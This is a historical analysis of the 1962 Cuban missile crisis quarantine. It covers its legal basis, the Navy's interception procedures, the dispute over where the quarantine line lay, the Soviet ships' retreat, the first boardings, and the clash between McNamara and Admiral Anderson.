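The name "quarantine" affected how the Navy worked. Boarding parties were to follow the Navy's manual on the law of naval warfare, but Dennison left out a subsection that applied only in wartime. He also ordered officers not to record in their logs that they were using prize procedures, the rules for capturing ships in war. The Navy's report still calls the officer who would bring a seized ship into port the "prize master".

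Finding a legal basis other than war took several days. The State Department's *Standing Committee Paper*, an early version of the blockade plan, assumed a formal declaration of war and set bringing down Castro as the maximum objective. By 19 October the advisers had moved away from this, and McCone wrote in *Memorandum from McCone to USIB members, October 19* that the government would avoid a formal declaration against Cuba if possible. A declaration would have been much harder to withdraw than an order to the Navy, and Congress would have had to vote for it.

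According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), Rusk said on 22 October that the best legal basis for the quarantine was the Rio Treaty, a 1947 mutual defense pact among the countries of the Americas. The treaty let Kennedy ask the OAS for support before he turned to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union could veto any Security Council resolution. Edwin Martin, the State Department official responsible for Latin America, had warned that going to the United Nations first would seriously weaken the OAS.

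The OAS approved the American resolution on 23 October by 19 votes to none. Uruguay abstained because its delegate had no instructions, but made the vote unanimous two days later. Cuba had no vote because the organization had excluded Castro's government earlier that year. Lawyers have since argued about whether the vote was enough, because the United Nations Charter requires the Security Council to authorize enforcement action by regional bodies.

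The resolution also covered much more than stopping ships, recommending that members take all necessary measures, "including the use of armed force", to keep out Soviet military supplies and prevent the missiles from ever becoming an active threat. Kennedy could have cited those words to justify an air strike, but he might have lost some members' support. By 24 October Brazil had said that it did not support force that might violate a country's territorial integrity.

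### How the Navy was to stop a ship

The Navy had orders for each stage of an encounter. A destroyer would approach in daylight, close enough to signal but too far away to be rammed. The crew would raise a flag signal meaning "You should stop at once" and repeat the message by lamp, radio and loudspeaker, in Russian if they had an interpreter. Seven interpreters boarded the cruiser *Canberra* on 22 October so that the Navy could share them among the force, but at least two captains on the line had none.

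If the ship stopped, a party would board it, read the cargo manifest and inspect the cargo. If they found nothing on the list of banned items, the American captain would let the ship go on to Cuba. If the Americans thought it was carrying banned weapons, they were to send it, wherever possible, to another port "of its own choice". A ship that announced it was going somewhere other than Cuba could leave without a search, so a Soviet captain could end the encounter by changing course, without admitting what was in his hold.

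If a ship did not stop, the destroyer would fire across its bow. The destroyer's crew could then use minimum force, aiming at parts such as the rudder and trying not to hurt anyone. A ship that refused a visit would be subject to seizure. The Navy would put aboard a temporary master, engineers and armed guards, and escort the ship to Charleston, Fort Lauderdale or one of two ports in Puerto Rico, where the Coast Guard would take over. If a boarding met organized resistance, the orders were to destroy the ship after giving passengers and crew time to leave.

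| Step | What Kennedy could still undo | What he could not |
|---|---|---|
| Signals and hailing | The ship could sail on after a short delay | Almost nothing lost |
| Sending the ship to another port | It could sail for Cuba later | The lost time |
| Warning shots | The destroyer could stop firing | The shots, if the other captain took them for an attack |
| Fire at the rudder | The United States could pay for repairs | Any deaths, and the fact of having fired on a Soviet ship |
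| Boarding and search | The party could leave and release the ship | Whatever the Americans had learned about the cargo |
| Custody | The United States could return the ship and crew | The humiliation, and any military secrets on board |
| Destruction | Nothing | The ship and any lives lost |

Once a destroyer had signaled, the pace of the encounter depended largely on the Soviet captain. The orders provided no intermediate response to armed resistance between seizing a ship and sinking it, and they left officers on the scene to judge when resistance was "organized". This fits poorly with Kennedy's proclamation, which limited force to "the extent necessary". The danger was probably greatest for ships carrying missiles or warheads, because the Soviet government had the strongest reasons to keep those out of American hands.

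The self-defense orders allowed a destroyer that was stopping a ship to attack any other vessel, submarine or aircraft whose actions "can reasonably be considered as threatening", without waiting for it to fire. This was already the Navy's peacetime rule, and McNamara approved its inclusion. On 21 October Anderson told Kennedy that if a Cuban missile boat or fighter plane took hostile action, he wanted to be able to destroy it, and that this would create a new situation. Several of the quarantine's steps could have given Kennedy time to think, but an officer at sea facing such a threat might have only seconds to decide.

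### The dispute over the 800-mile line

The Navy wanted to stop Soviet ships far from Cuba to keep its own ships out of reach of aircraft based on the island, but Kennedy wanted to wait until the Soviet ships came closer so that Khrushchev would have time to think.

In his memoir *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969), the president's brother, gives the best-known account of the decision to move the quarantine line closer to Cuba. The Navy planned to intercept ships 800 miles from the island, beyond the range of Cuban-based planes, so the first encounter would come within hours of the start. On the evening of 23 October, David Ormsby-Gore, the British ambassador and a friend of the president, suggested giving the Soviets more time. The president telephoned McNamara and had the line moved in to 500 miles. A freighter making 15 knots would have needed about 20 hours to cover the extra 300 miles.

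In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of how governments make decisions, the political scientist Graham Allison concluded that the line was still 500 miles out on 25 October and that "the blockade was not moved as the President ordered". In his view the Navy had resisted, which probably forced Kennedy to give the Soviets time by letting one or more of their ships through instead. Allison used the episode to show how a large organization's routines can limit even a president. In *A Research Note on the Quarantine of Cuba* (1978), Dan Caldwell checked the recorded positions of eleven American ships and, like Robert Kennedy, placed the original line farther out.

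Neither argument fits the Navy's records well. The Navy's report puts twelve destroyers on an arc 500 miles from Cape Maysi, at the eastern tip of Cuba, on 24 October, and the coordinates it lists for the ships at both ends are about 500 nautical miles from the cape. Ward recalled that planners had already settled on this distance when he was first briefed on 20 October, three days before the conversation with Ormsby-Gore. The Navy's operating order of 21 October also specified 500 miles. Only five of Caldwell's eleven ships had stations on the line. Most of the ships were still sailing to their positions before the morning of the 24th, and afterwards they often left them to refuel or follow Soviet vessels, so their movements cannot show that the line moved.

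Allison was therefore right about where the line was but probably wrong about why. If Kennedy did ask for 500 miles, the line was already there. Open defiance by the Navy is also hard to believe, because the White House plotted the ships' positions on its own charts and McNamara visited the Navy's operations room every day. Anderson denied any defiance. The tanker that the Navy let through on 25 October was carrying only petroleum, so disobedience is not needed to explain its passage.

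The origin of the 800-mile figure is still unclear. Taylor and the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger remembered it too. It may have come from an earlier plan for a total blockade, although a line that far out would have needed more ships and much more refueling at sea. Or Robert Kennedy may have misunderstood his brother's request.

Kennedy most likely changed where the first boardings would happen and left the destroyers where they were. Ward's orders did not at first tell him to wait for Soviet ships to reach the arc. Dennison later said the line was not static and the Navy "went out to intercept" ships whose positions it knew. Scott Sagan, in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985), concluded that Kennedy's order only ensured that the line would be where the Navy had originally planned it. On this reading, American ships could still identify and follow Soviet ships farther out,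 but would not board them before the 500-mile arc. This fits most of the evidence, but it is a reconstruction, since officers who served in the quarantine did not remember an order forbidding interceptions beyond the arc.

The extra time did not matter for the ships carrying weapons, because most of them had already reversed course around midday on 23 October, before Ormsby-Gore spoke to the president. The military reason for the distance was also weaker than it seemed. According to Ward, Anderson agreed on 20 October that Cuban forces were not a serious threat beyond about 180 nautical miles. On 30 October, after deciding that Cuban planes posed little danger, the Navy moved the line to within about 280 nautical miles of the island at its nearest point. The new line needed ten destroyers instead of sixteen.

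### Loosening and ending the quarantine

Kennedy could ease the quarantine without ending it. On 26 October the Joint Chiefs announced a system of clearance certificates. Before a ship left a foreign port, an American consulate could inspect its papers and certify that it carried nothing on the prohibited list. Customs officers would do the same in American ports. The Navy could still stop a certified ship, but it would have less reason to. The American consul in Moscow sent the procedure to the Soviet foreign ministry the next day, according to the Wilson Center's *Telegram from USSR Foreign Ministry to Soviet diplomats* (1962). This moved part of the inspection from the open sea, where a refusal could lead to gunfire, to an office, where a refusal would only leave the ship without a certificate.

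After Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October, Dennison ordered his ships not to board other ships or take any other forceful action until further notice, and to challenge them only by visual signals. The U.S. Navy's *Abeyance and Negotiation* describes this looser phase, in which ships could pass once they had identified themselves and a boarding required approval from higher authority. The warships stayed at sea, so Kennedy could have resumed boardings with one order.

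The proclamation contained no end date and no condition for lifting the quarantine. McNamara said on 21 October that the United States could not lift it while Soviet weapons remained in Cuba. Rusk wanted a halt to work on the missiles, under United Nations inspection, before any talks. Kennedy asked why he could not first demand that the missiles leave and negotiate a less favorable settlement later if he had to. Leaving the terms out of the proclamation allowed him to do this, but Khrushchev could not be sure what would be enough to end the quarantine.

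On 26 October the United Nations secretary-general, U Thant, proposed that Cuba stop work on the bases and the United States suspend the quarantine while they negotiated. Anderson wanted any pause to last no more than 48 hours, with United Nations observers at every missile site and bomber base. Without observers, Soviet crews could have finished more launchers while American ships stood aside. Suspending the quarantine would have been easier to reverse than new construction, since the Navy could have gone back to stopping ships in a few hours but could not have undone work on the bases.

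Kennedy kept the quarantine for more than three weeks after the agreement of 28 October. The Navy had counted 42 missiles on the decks of departing Soviet ships by 11 November, but bombers were also on the banned list, and he wanted those out of Cuba too. He ended the quarantine on 20 November, when Khrushchev promised to remove them, although the last bombers did not leave until December. He also terminated the authority the proclamation had given McNamara, as the note to *United States. Proclamation 3504* (1963) records.

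## What did the Soviet ships do when the quarantine began?

On 23 October, Khrushchev turned back most of the ships carrying weapons, but Washington took more than a day to find out. On the morning of 24 October, Kennedy and his advisers believed that two Soviet ships were about to reach the quarantine line, though both were already sailing home. Once he learned that ships had turned back, Kennedy had to decide which of the remaining ones, if any, the Navy should stop.

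### The famous version

The best-known account is Robert Kennedy's. A few minutes after ten, as the quarantine took effect, McNamara told the ExComm that two Soviet ships, the *Gagarin* and the *Komiles*, were within a few miles of the line. A Soviet submarine had moved between them, and the Navy expected to stop and board at least one of the ships before eleven. The president covered his mouth with his hand and opened and closed his fist. At 10:25 a messenger brought McCone a note, and by 10:32 the ExComm had heard that six ships at the edge of the line had stopped or turned back toward the Soviet Union. A later report raised the number to twenty.

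Rusk is supposed to have summed up the confrontation by telling Bundy that the two sides were "eyeball to eyeball" and that the Soviets had blinked first. The phrase soon reached the public. According to Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Kennedy gave a long off-the-record interview to a journalist friend, Charles Bartlett. Bartlett and Stuart Alsop then wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that Kennedy had gone "eyeball to eyeball" with Khrushchev and never lost his nerve.

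Scholars repeated the story into the late 1990s, and it became the climax of the 2000 film *Thirteen Days*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has also published a version. *NSA and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Johnson and Hatch, 2014) reports that radio intercepts showed the Soviet ships "stopped dead in the water" outside the ring of American warships.

### Khrushchev's order of 23 October

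In *One Minute To Midnight*, the journalist Michael Dobbs (2008) plotted the ships' positions from Soviet and American records and found that no such encounter took place. Moscow had ordered 16 ships to reverse course early on 23 October. Two days later, Captain Isaac Kidd, a senior Navy official, wrote in a note for the record that the ships had turned at 3 a.m. Washington time. That was eight hours after Kennedy's speech and 31 hours before the quarantine took effect.

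The Presidium, the Soviet Communist Party's top decision-making body, made the decision. Scholars have translated Vladimir Malin's brief notes of its discussions as the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962). The members first met at 10 p.m. Moscow time on 22 October, four hours before Kennedy's speech, knowing only that he was about to announce something about Cuba.

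Malinovsky, the defense minister, guessed that the speech was an election stunt and doubted that the Americans could attack at once. Khrushchev was more worried. He said he had wanted to intimidate and restrain the United States, not to unleash a war, and that a Soviet response to an American attack could lead to a large one. He thought Kennedy might declare a blockade, attack Cuba, or do nothing. The members discussed instructions that would let Soviet troops use short-range nuclear weapons against an airborne landing, but not the long-range missiles without orders from Moscow. Malinovsky advised waiting until 1 a.m. to avoid giving the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons.

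The text of the speech reached Khrushchev about an hour before Kennedy delivered it, and the meeting adjourned. When it resumed at 10 a.m. in Moscow, the members knew that they faced a blockade. Malin's notes of this second session record no further discussion of using nuclear weapons. Khrushchev ordered home the ships that had not yet reached Cuba, and Malin noted that everyone agreed. Ships still in the Mediterranean were to go back to the Black Sea. The members also discussed what to tell Castro. According to the notes, the operation had been half successful, and the Soviet Union could send weapons again later if it needed to. Khrushchev's recall of the ships was therefore reversible too.

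Khrushchev turned some ships around but let five continue because they were so close to Cuba that American warships had little chance of catching them. One was the *Aleksandrovsk*, which was carrying 24 one-megaton warheads for the R-14 missiles and 44 smaller ones for cruise missiles. The Presidium diverted it from Mariel to the nearest port, La Isabela, where it arrived at dawn on 23 October with its escort, the *Almatyevsk*. The ships carrying the R-14 missiles themselves were farther out and turned back. Dobbs's list of five does not include the *Leninsky Komsomol*, a freighter that arrived with bombers on the 24th, so the true number may be higher. Tankers and ships with civilian cargo also kept going, and Khrushchev left four submarines near the quarantine line.

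The hour of the order is less certain than the day. The Presidium's second session began at the time Kidd's note gives for the ships' turn, so either his time is a little early or Khrushchev sent the order before his colleagues approved it. According to the NSA's *A Reconsideration of the Role of SIGINT during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, American listeners heard the Odessa shipping station tell all ships early on 23 October that Moscow would now send them orders, and messages followed all day. Some captains may not have turned until around midday, which would still have been 22 hours before the quarantine began.

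Khrushchev may not have settled everything with one order. The first item in the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), the notes for 25 October, records his decision to return a ship carrying "special cargo". Malin did not name the ship. The archive's editors think the decision covered the R-14 missiles, although they write in their notes on the earlier session that the ships carrying those missiles had already received orders to turn back. One ship may have waited at sea for two days, or the Presidium may have been confirming an order it had already given.

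### What the speech and the delay each achieved

Khrushchev gave up the missile shipments before any American warship had challenged a Soviet freighter. He was reacting to Kennedy's announcement and to a navy he knew could enforce it. According to Dobbs, he did not want to risk a confrontation at sea. Malin's notes of the Presidium meeting support this. They also suggest that the night might have gone differently if Kennedy had announced an attack, because the Presidium had been discussing nuclear weapons a few hours earlier. The notes are too short to show whether its members would have used them.

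The 39-hour delay between Kennedy's speech and the start of the quarantine also helped because no American officer had orders to stop a Soviet ship while Moscow was still instructing its captains. The captains could turn around without an American destroyer in sight, so none of them had to choose between submitting to a search and resisting one. Khrushchev cannot have been reacting to the deadline of 10 a.m. on 24 October, because the speech named no starting time and Kennedy signed the proclamation about 16 hours after the ships received their orders.

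### How the news reached the White House

Washington was slow to learn of the retreat.

| Washington time | At sea | In Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October, about 3 a.m. | Sixteen ships receive orders to turn back | Nobody knows |
| 23 October, 9:30 p.m. | They are sailing away from Cuba | Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin tells Robert Kennedy that, as far as he knows, their orders are to go through |
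| 24 October, about 9 a.m. | The same | The Navy receives a first, inconclusive report that ships have reversed course |
| 24 October, after 10 a.m. | The *Kimovsk* and *Yuri Gagarin* are more than 500 nautical miles from the line | McNamara expects to intercept them around noon |
| 24 October, 10:45 to 11 a.m. | The *Essex* receives orders not to intercept | The ExComm believes that it has just avoided a clash |
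| 24 October, 5 p.m. | The ships are still heading home | McCone records that a Navy ship had confronted the *Kimovsk* |

Analysts had two ways to locate a Soviet ship. They could intercept the position its captain reported, or they could use several radio stations on the Atlantic coast to find the direction his signals came from. According to the NSA, the second method placed a ship only within a circle 25 to 90 nautical miles in radius. A freighter making 15 knots needed six hours to sail 90 nautical miles, so analysts needed several fixes over many hours to tell whether it had stopped or turned.

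The NSA received inconclusive reports throughout the night of 23 October that ships were turning. Dobbs says the agency did not tell Flag Plot, the Navy's operations room in the Pentagon, until 10:40 a.m. The U.S. Navy's report says Flag Plot received a first report at about nine, during McNamara's shipping briefing, but nobody told him because it was inconclusive. The 10:40 message may have been the confirmation.

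At the ExComm meeting, McNamara was estimating the ships' positions from their last known course and speed, a method called dead reckoning. In the transcript published by the National Security Archive, he says that the ships will be approaching the line at noon "if our dead reckoning is correct". He thought the *Kimovsk* (Robert Kennedy's "Komiles") was the more important target. The *Gagarin* had declared a cargo of "technical material" at Conakry, in Guinea, which he considered a typical cover for weapons. His information pointed to a clash because he was projecting both ships along a course they had abandoned.

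McCone then read out a note from naval intelligence saying that all six Soviet ships identified "in Cuban waters" had stopped or reversed course. He said he did not know what "Cuban waters" meant, and Kennedy asked whether the ships were leaving Cuba or arriving. McCone went out to ask and reported that they were bound for Cuba, although the line of longitude he gave was probably wrong.

*Record of Action of the Third Meeting of the Executive Committee* (Bundy, 1962) reports that President Kennedy ordered the Navy to intercept nothing for at least another hour while his staff sought clearer information. Admiral Anderson radioed the commander of the *Essex* group directly and told him to keep watching the *Kimovsk* but not to intercept it. If the ships had been as close as Robert Kennedy remembered, this order would have arrived during the half hour in which he expected a boarding. The president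 also insisted that nobody leak the news about the ships.

A false account of a confrontation at sea was already forming that day. At 5 p.m. McCone, the head of the CIA, dictated a note citing reports that the Navy had tried to intercept the *Kimovsk* at 10:35 and that the ship had turned around when a Navy vessel confronted it. He believed this, so memoir writers did not need to invent a confrontation. Robert Kennedy was also right that the people in the room were afraid, since they expected a battle.

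### Khrushchev's letter of 24 October

Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy as if he were sending his ships on to Cuba, although they were already sailing home. Kennedy had asked him on 23 October to instruct Soviet captains not to challenge the quarantine. In his reply, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 24, 1962* (Khrushchev, 1962), Khrushchev called the quarantine an ultimatum and the American actions "outright banditry". He argued that the Organization of American States had no authority to approve the quarantine and that Kennedy himself would have rejected similar demands. He said he could not tell Soviet captains to obey the American navy. If the Americans committed "piratical acts" on the high seas, he warned, the Soviet Union would protect its rights and had everything it needed to do so.

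Khrushchev refused to recognize the quarantine, but he never wrote that ships carrying weapons would try to break it. He could keep refusing and still avoid a fight because the ships most likely to cause one had turned back.

The State Department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between McNamara and Ball, October 24* records Ball reading McNamara the last paragraph of Khrushchev's message that night and commenting that Khrushchev had "laid the gauntlet down". McNamara answered that Khrushchev was going to clear out the ships with offensive weapons and test the quarantine with others. The next day's reports supported his prediction. *Soviets Continue to Seek Abandonment of Quarantine While Missiles Stay* (Hilsman, 1962), a note to Rusk from the State Department's intelligence chief, said that apparently only tankers were still on course for Cuba.

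### Whether to stop anyone

With the weapons ships gone, several of Kennedy's advisers met in the White House Situation Room on the afternoon of 24 October to decide whether the Navy should still stop the others. Ball began by arguing against intercepting any ship, since the Soviets had apparently turned back all those with offensive weapons. Admiral Claude Ricketts, the Navy's second-ranking officer, disagreed. He said it would look bad to declare a blockade and then not intercept a ship, whatever the ships were carrying. After a long discussion, most of the group agreed with him and recommended an interception to the president. They decided to photograph the ships that were going home, along with their deck cargo, rather than chase them.

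Ricketts had a reasonable point, because Khrushchev had just written that he did not accept the quarantine and might have taken inaction as permission to send the weapons ships back toward Cuba. But a boarding would now risk violence without keeping any missiles out of Cuba. By evening Ball had adopted Ricketts's position. When McNamara told him the Navy could ask a tanker for its name, cargo and destination and let it go, Ball said this made nonsense of the quarantine. McNamara replied that a tanker with nothing on its deck could not be hiding weapons, because the openings into its tanks were too small. He thought hailing a ship established the principle, and a captain who refused to answer would give the Navy a good reason to board.

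### The *Bucharest* and the East German liner

The Soviet tanker *Bucharest* reached the quarantine line first. American ships lost track of it during the night and found it again at 5 a.m. on 25 October, already inside the line. The destroyer *Gearing* signaled by lamp, and the tanker's captain answered that his ship was the *Bucharest*, from the Black Sea and bound for Cuba. He dipped his flag, and the Americans returned the salute and greeted him in Russian. He said he was carrying only petroleum, and photographs showed no cargo on deck.

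Some of Kennedy's advisers, now including McNamara, wanted to board the tanker *Bucharest* so that Khrushchev would not mistake American intentions. According to the CIA's *Executive Committee Meeting 10/25/1962* (1962), McNamara told the ExComm at ten that no Navy ship had orders to board, and recommended boarding Soviet-bloc ships at once and then the *Bucharest*. Kennedy instead ordered that the first ship boarded should not belong to the Soviet bloc, since Khrushchev seemed to want to avoid a direct confrontation. At eleven Gilpatric told the Navy not to stop or harass the tanker. Robert Kennedy places the final decision that evening, and recalls the president saying that he did not want to push Khrushchev into a corner from which he could not escape.

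Kennedy lost only some prestige by letting the tanker *Bucharest* pass, because oil was not on the banned list. According to the JFK Library's summary of the next ExComm meeting, McCone described a celebration in Havana when the ship arrived.

On the afternoon of 25 October, the destroyer *Pierce* approached the next ship. Its crew took it for a Lebanese freighter, but it was an East German cruise ship, the *Völkerfreundschaft*, with about 1,500 people aboard. Advisers who favored stopping it pointed out that it was not Soviet, so a boarding would not directly involve Soviet prestige or violate U Thant's request to leave Soviet ships alone. Kennedy thought that too many lives were at risk if something went wrong, and at 10:34 p.m. the Navy let it go.

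### The *Marucla*

The *Pierce* had been looking for the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-registered freighter. Robert Kennedy wrote that his brother had "carefully and personally selected" it as the first ship to board. It had a Panamanian owner but was sailing from Riga under a Soviet charter. Boarding it would show Khrushchev that the quarantine was real without directly insulting the Soviet Union.

According to the Navy's account, Gilpatric passed on an order on the morning of 25 October to stop a ship from outside the Soviet bloc that day, as long as it was not a tanker. Officers looked for one, preferably British. They considered a Greek ship whose captain had already declared his cargo and asked permission to proceed, then settled on the *Marucla*, whose name someone had misread as "Zaruwi". The president probably chose the kind of ship and left the Navy to find it. Some of the destroyers had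 been heading for the nearest ships under any flag, and the change of plan scattered them. Later that day the ExComm received a false report that the *Marucla* had turned around and heard that no ship had been boarded, according to the State Department's *Executive Committee record of action, October 25*.

A plane from the *Essex* spotted the freighter at 9 p.m., and two destroyers, the *Pierce* and the *Joseph P. Kennedy Jr.*, met it before 11 p.m. Their orders had been to board at any hour, but their superiors told them to wait for daylight.

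An American party boarded the *Marucla* at 7:50 a.m. on 26 October. The manifest listed sulphur, asbestos, newsprint, lathes and car parts, and there were twelve trucks on deck. The crew had sealed the holds, and the Americans opened only one, which they chose because its contents included "electro-measuring instruments". They left after half an hour, and the ship sailed on to Havana. The search was too brief to prove that the ship carried no weapons, but the captain's cooperation gave Kennedy the example of a peaceful boarding that he wanted.

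### Two circles on the chart

The Soviet government had meanwhile asked the State Department to define an area outside which the Americans would leave Soviet merchant ships alone. On 25 October the department described the idea to Anderson as a "sanitized box" that Soviet ships would not enter and beyond which the Navy would not stop them. He first thought of keeping ships with Soviet-bloc arms east of the 60th meridian for no more than 48 hours. The planners settled on two overlapping circles, each with a radius of 500 miles, around Havana and Cape Maysi, and the Navy could now board ships bound for Cuba only inside them.

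This limited American warships, which until then could intercept a suspicious ship wherever they found it. But it also meant that a Soviet captain with clear instructions could wait outside the circles while Moscow decided what to do. The Soviet tanker *Grozny* had already stopped in the Atlantic, well to the east. Gilpatric had wanted the Navy in position to board it on 26 October, and McNamara suspected that the tanks on its deck held missile fuel, although CIA officials had correctly concluded that they held ammonia for a nickel plant. A destroyer set out to intercept the tanker that morning, but the Navy called it back and had planes watch the tanker instead.

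## Why did McNamara and the Navy clash over how to run it?

Kennedy could choose which ship to stop, but officers hundreds of miles away had to stop it, and McNamara wanted to know exactly how they would do so. Admiral Anderson, the chief of naval operations, thought the Navy knew how to run a blockade and McNamara should not interfere. They quarreled at the Pentagon on the evening of 23 or 24 October. The quarrel became one of the most famous stories of the crisis, although accounts disagree about the day, the room and what was said.

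### Two ideas of an interception

On 23 October, Kennedy worried that a fight could break out if the Navy stopped a Soviet ship whose captain refused a search. McNamara was told to review the Navy's orders closely. His deputy, Gilpatric, arranged a briefing with Anderson for that evening, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), which draws on journals kept by the two men's military aides. Gilpatric wanted to hear the "exact methods" the Navy would use. He also wanted the first ship stopped to be one that probably carried banned weapons, not what Rusk had called a "baby food ship".

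McNamara later told the broadcaster WGBH that the quarantine was meant to send a political message, not to start a war. He said a shot through a tanker's rudder might set the ship on fire, which would send the wrong message even if the gunners had followed the manual. He had told Anderson that nobody was to fire without his personal permission, which he would not give before talking to Kennedy.

Anderson believed he already had the president's confidence. According to Pocalyko (1987), Kennedy had told him, "This is up to the Navy," and Anderson had answered that the Navy would not let him down. On 23 October he sent McNamara a memorandum about the first planned interceptions. He added that he did not intend to interfere with Admiral Dennison (the Atlantic commander) or the admirals at sea unless new intelligence came in. The memorandum is the best evidence of his view because he wrote it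 at the time.

The law favored McNamara. Under a 1958 reorganization, orders ran from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the commander in the field, with the Joint Chiefs as advisers. But on 19 October the Chiefs had returned to an older practice and made Anderson their agent for operations around Cuba, which put him between McNamara and Dennison. Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, which draws heavily on letters and interviews with retired officers, argues that this older system assumed a commander would receive an objective and general guidelines and work out the rest. McNamara, however, was trying to control the operation closely.

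The two men also disliked each other. They had clashed over a new fighter plane and a military pay bill, and Anderson thought McNamara arrogant. Bouchard concludes that the argument was not about substantial policy and that each man felt the other was treating him with contempt. That underrates the disagreement, since Anderson's memorandum and McNamara's ban on firing reflected opposite views of who should decide what happened at sea.

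### What happened at the Pentagon

The journalist Elie Abel published the popular account of the clash in *The Missile Crisis* (1966), and Allison repeated it in *Essence of Decision*. On the evening of 24 October, McNamara went to Flag Plot and questioned Anderson about the first interception, including whether each ship had a Russian speaker aboard. Anderson waved the *Manual of Naval Regulations* at him and said it was all there. McNamara replied that he did not care what John Paul Jones, the naval hero of the American Revolution, would have done. Anderson suggested that McNamara and Gilpatric go back to their offices and let the Navy run the blockade.

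Part of this story is almost certainly wrong. Bouchard points out that the Navy's regulations contained no guidance on blockades. If Anderson held up a book, it was probably *Law of Naval Warfare*, the manual that the quarantine orders told boarding parties to follow. The story may also have come from only one side. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Anderson, George W. Vol. II Index* (2018), the guide to his oral history, describes the incident as "reported later by McNamara's people".

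In McNamara's account, he asked Anderson what the Navy would do if the Soviet crew did not understand English, then if they ignored the signal flags, then if they ignored a warning shot. Anderson lost his temper and said the Navy had been carrying out blockades successfully since the days of John Paul Jones. After McNamara repeated that nobody was to fire without his permission, Anderson said "yes sir" and walked out.

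McNamara probably merged several evenings in his memory. He put the quarantine line 600 miles from Cuba instead of 500. He recalled a tanker and the destroyer *Kennedy*, but the first planned targets were the freighters *Kimovsk* and *Gagarin*, and the *Joseph P. Kennedy Jr.* became important only when it helped to stop the *Marucla*. He had also approved the sequence of signals, warning shots and fire at the rudder himself on 21 October, so he already knew of these steps, though he may have been making Anderson spell out the consequences.

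Anderson gave a calmer account 25 years later, which Pocalyko published. In it, McNamara and Gilpatric arrived in the late afternoon or early evening of 24 October and asked questions whose answers were highly classified. Some people in the room were not cleared to hear them, so Anderson took the visitors to an inner room, where they heard the full explanation. As they left, he suggested that he and McNamara return to their offices, and added, "we'll take care of things." He realized only later that this had angered McNamara.

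Anderson's dates are not reliable either. In the same interview he said that he first saw photographs of the missiles in about the first days of October, two weeks before the U-2 took them. But his account could explain why historians disagree about the room. *The Secretary and CNO on 23–24 October 1962* (Manthorpe, 2013) places important events of those two days in Intelligence Plot, where naval intelligence officers briefed people with the right clearance. This separate room beside Flag Plot was probably the inner room that Anderson remembered.

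| Source | Evening | Place and people |
|---|---|---|
| Abel and Allison | 24 October | Flag Plot, with Anderson |
| McNamara, for WGBH | 23 or 24 October | Flag Plot, with Anderson and some thirty admirals |
| Anderson, in Pocalyko | 24 October | The Navy's command center, then an inner room |
| Aides' journals, from the National Security Archive | 23 October, about 8:15 p.m. | Flag Plot briefing, which the editors link to the quarrel |
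| U.S. Navy | 24 October, about 9:45 p.m. | Intelligence Plot, with Admiral Ricketts as duty officer |
| U.S. Navy | 25 October, 10:25 p.m. | Intelligence Plot, with Anderson |

The U.S. Navy's chronicle records no quarrel on any of these nights. It does record that at 8:45 p.m. on 23 October McNamara asked about the first ships the Navy would intercept, and that Anderson consulted Dennison and replied in the memorandum. This closely matches the aides' journals. The following evening, Ricketts was handling McNamara's calls and questions. The quarrel therefore more likely took place on the 23rd, although Anderson remembered it as the 24th.

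Both men agreed that McNamara pressed for details and that Anderson resented it, and Anderson confirmed that he sent McNamara back to his office. It is much less certain that Anderson waved a manual, or exactly what the two men said about John Paul Jones. The quarrel may also have been why Kennedy did not reappoint Anderson in June 1963 and sent him to Portugal as ambassador. Manthorpe notes that other writers have blamed Anderson's relationship with McNamara.

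### The Navy's case for delegation

Orders from Washington often traveled slowly. During the crisis the Atlantic Fleet's monthly message traffic more than tripled, and officers marked so many messages urgent that even those had to wait. The captain who ran Flag Plot recalled that the highest-priority messages took up to 48 hours to arrive. Captain Donald Lassell, who commanded the patrol between Florida and Cuba, sent an urgent recall to his flagship, no more than 150 miles away. The message took 38 hours to get through, and he had to send the order by helicopter.

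On 23 October, Rear Admiral Ernest Christiansen, commander of the *Essex* group, did not receive the message ordering his carrier to join the quarantine force. The Navy was relying on the *Essex* to intercept a Soviet ship the next morning. According to Bouchard, the carrier could do so only because Christiansen had guessed that such an order was coming and had already moved closer on his own authority.

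Technical faults put radio circuits out of action less than 10 percent of the time. The communications trouble came from the volume of traffic, and Bouchard blames much of that on Kennedy's practice of approving each military step separately. Admiral Dennison recalled having to tell stations in Washington to get off his radio circuits.

Washington also did not know enough to direct ships closely. On the morning of 24 October, McNamara was still planning to intercept two freighters that had already turned back. The Navy was partly to blame, because Flag Plot had not passed on its first report of the turn. That night McNamara asked for a call if any American ship made contact with a Soviet one. The ships were to report to the chief of naval operations, who would contact McNamara before they boarded a vessel or took any other action.

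The White House had less direct control over the ships than popular accounts suggest. Allison wrote that political leaders repeatedly gave orders directly to commanders at sea, but Bouchard wrote to or interviewed some three dozen captains from the crisis, and none had heard Kennedy or McNamara on the radio. Orders went from McNamara through Taylor or Anderson to Dennison, and then to Vice Admiral Ward. Kennedy decided which ships to board and left the method to the Navy. While the boarding party searched the *Marucla*, Ward and the Atlantic headquarters occasionally asked questions, but those listening in the White House and Flag Plot stayed silent.

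The clearest case of bypassing the chain of command was Anderson's own. On 24 October, less than a day after writing that he would not interfere with the admirals at sea, he skipped both Dennison and Ward and radioed Christiansen on the *Essex* to pass on the White House's order not to intercept the *Kimovsk*. Direct control worked well for this order, which was short, urgent, and based on information that Washington had and the *Essex* might not.

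Much of the friction came from uncertainty about who should make which decisions. When the Navy moves a ship from one commander to another, it names the moment of transfer so the captain knows whose orders to follow. The White House had no such procedure, and it would leave an operation alone, suddenly intervene, and then turn to something else. Bouchard blames both sides. McNamara had not worked out a method with the officers beforehand. Taylor, the only one of the Chiefs who regularly attended the ExComm, apparently never raised the problem. Anderson and Dennison tried to keep civilians out instead of working out how to involve them. Anderson later admitted that the Joint Chiefs' command post would have been a better place to run the operation than Flag Plot.

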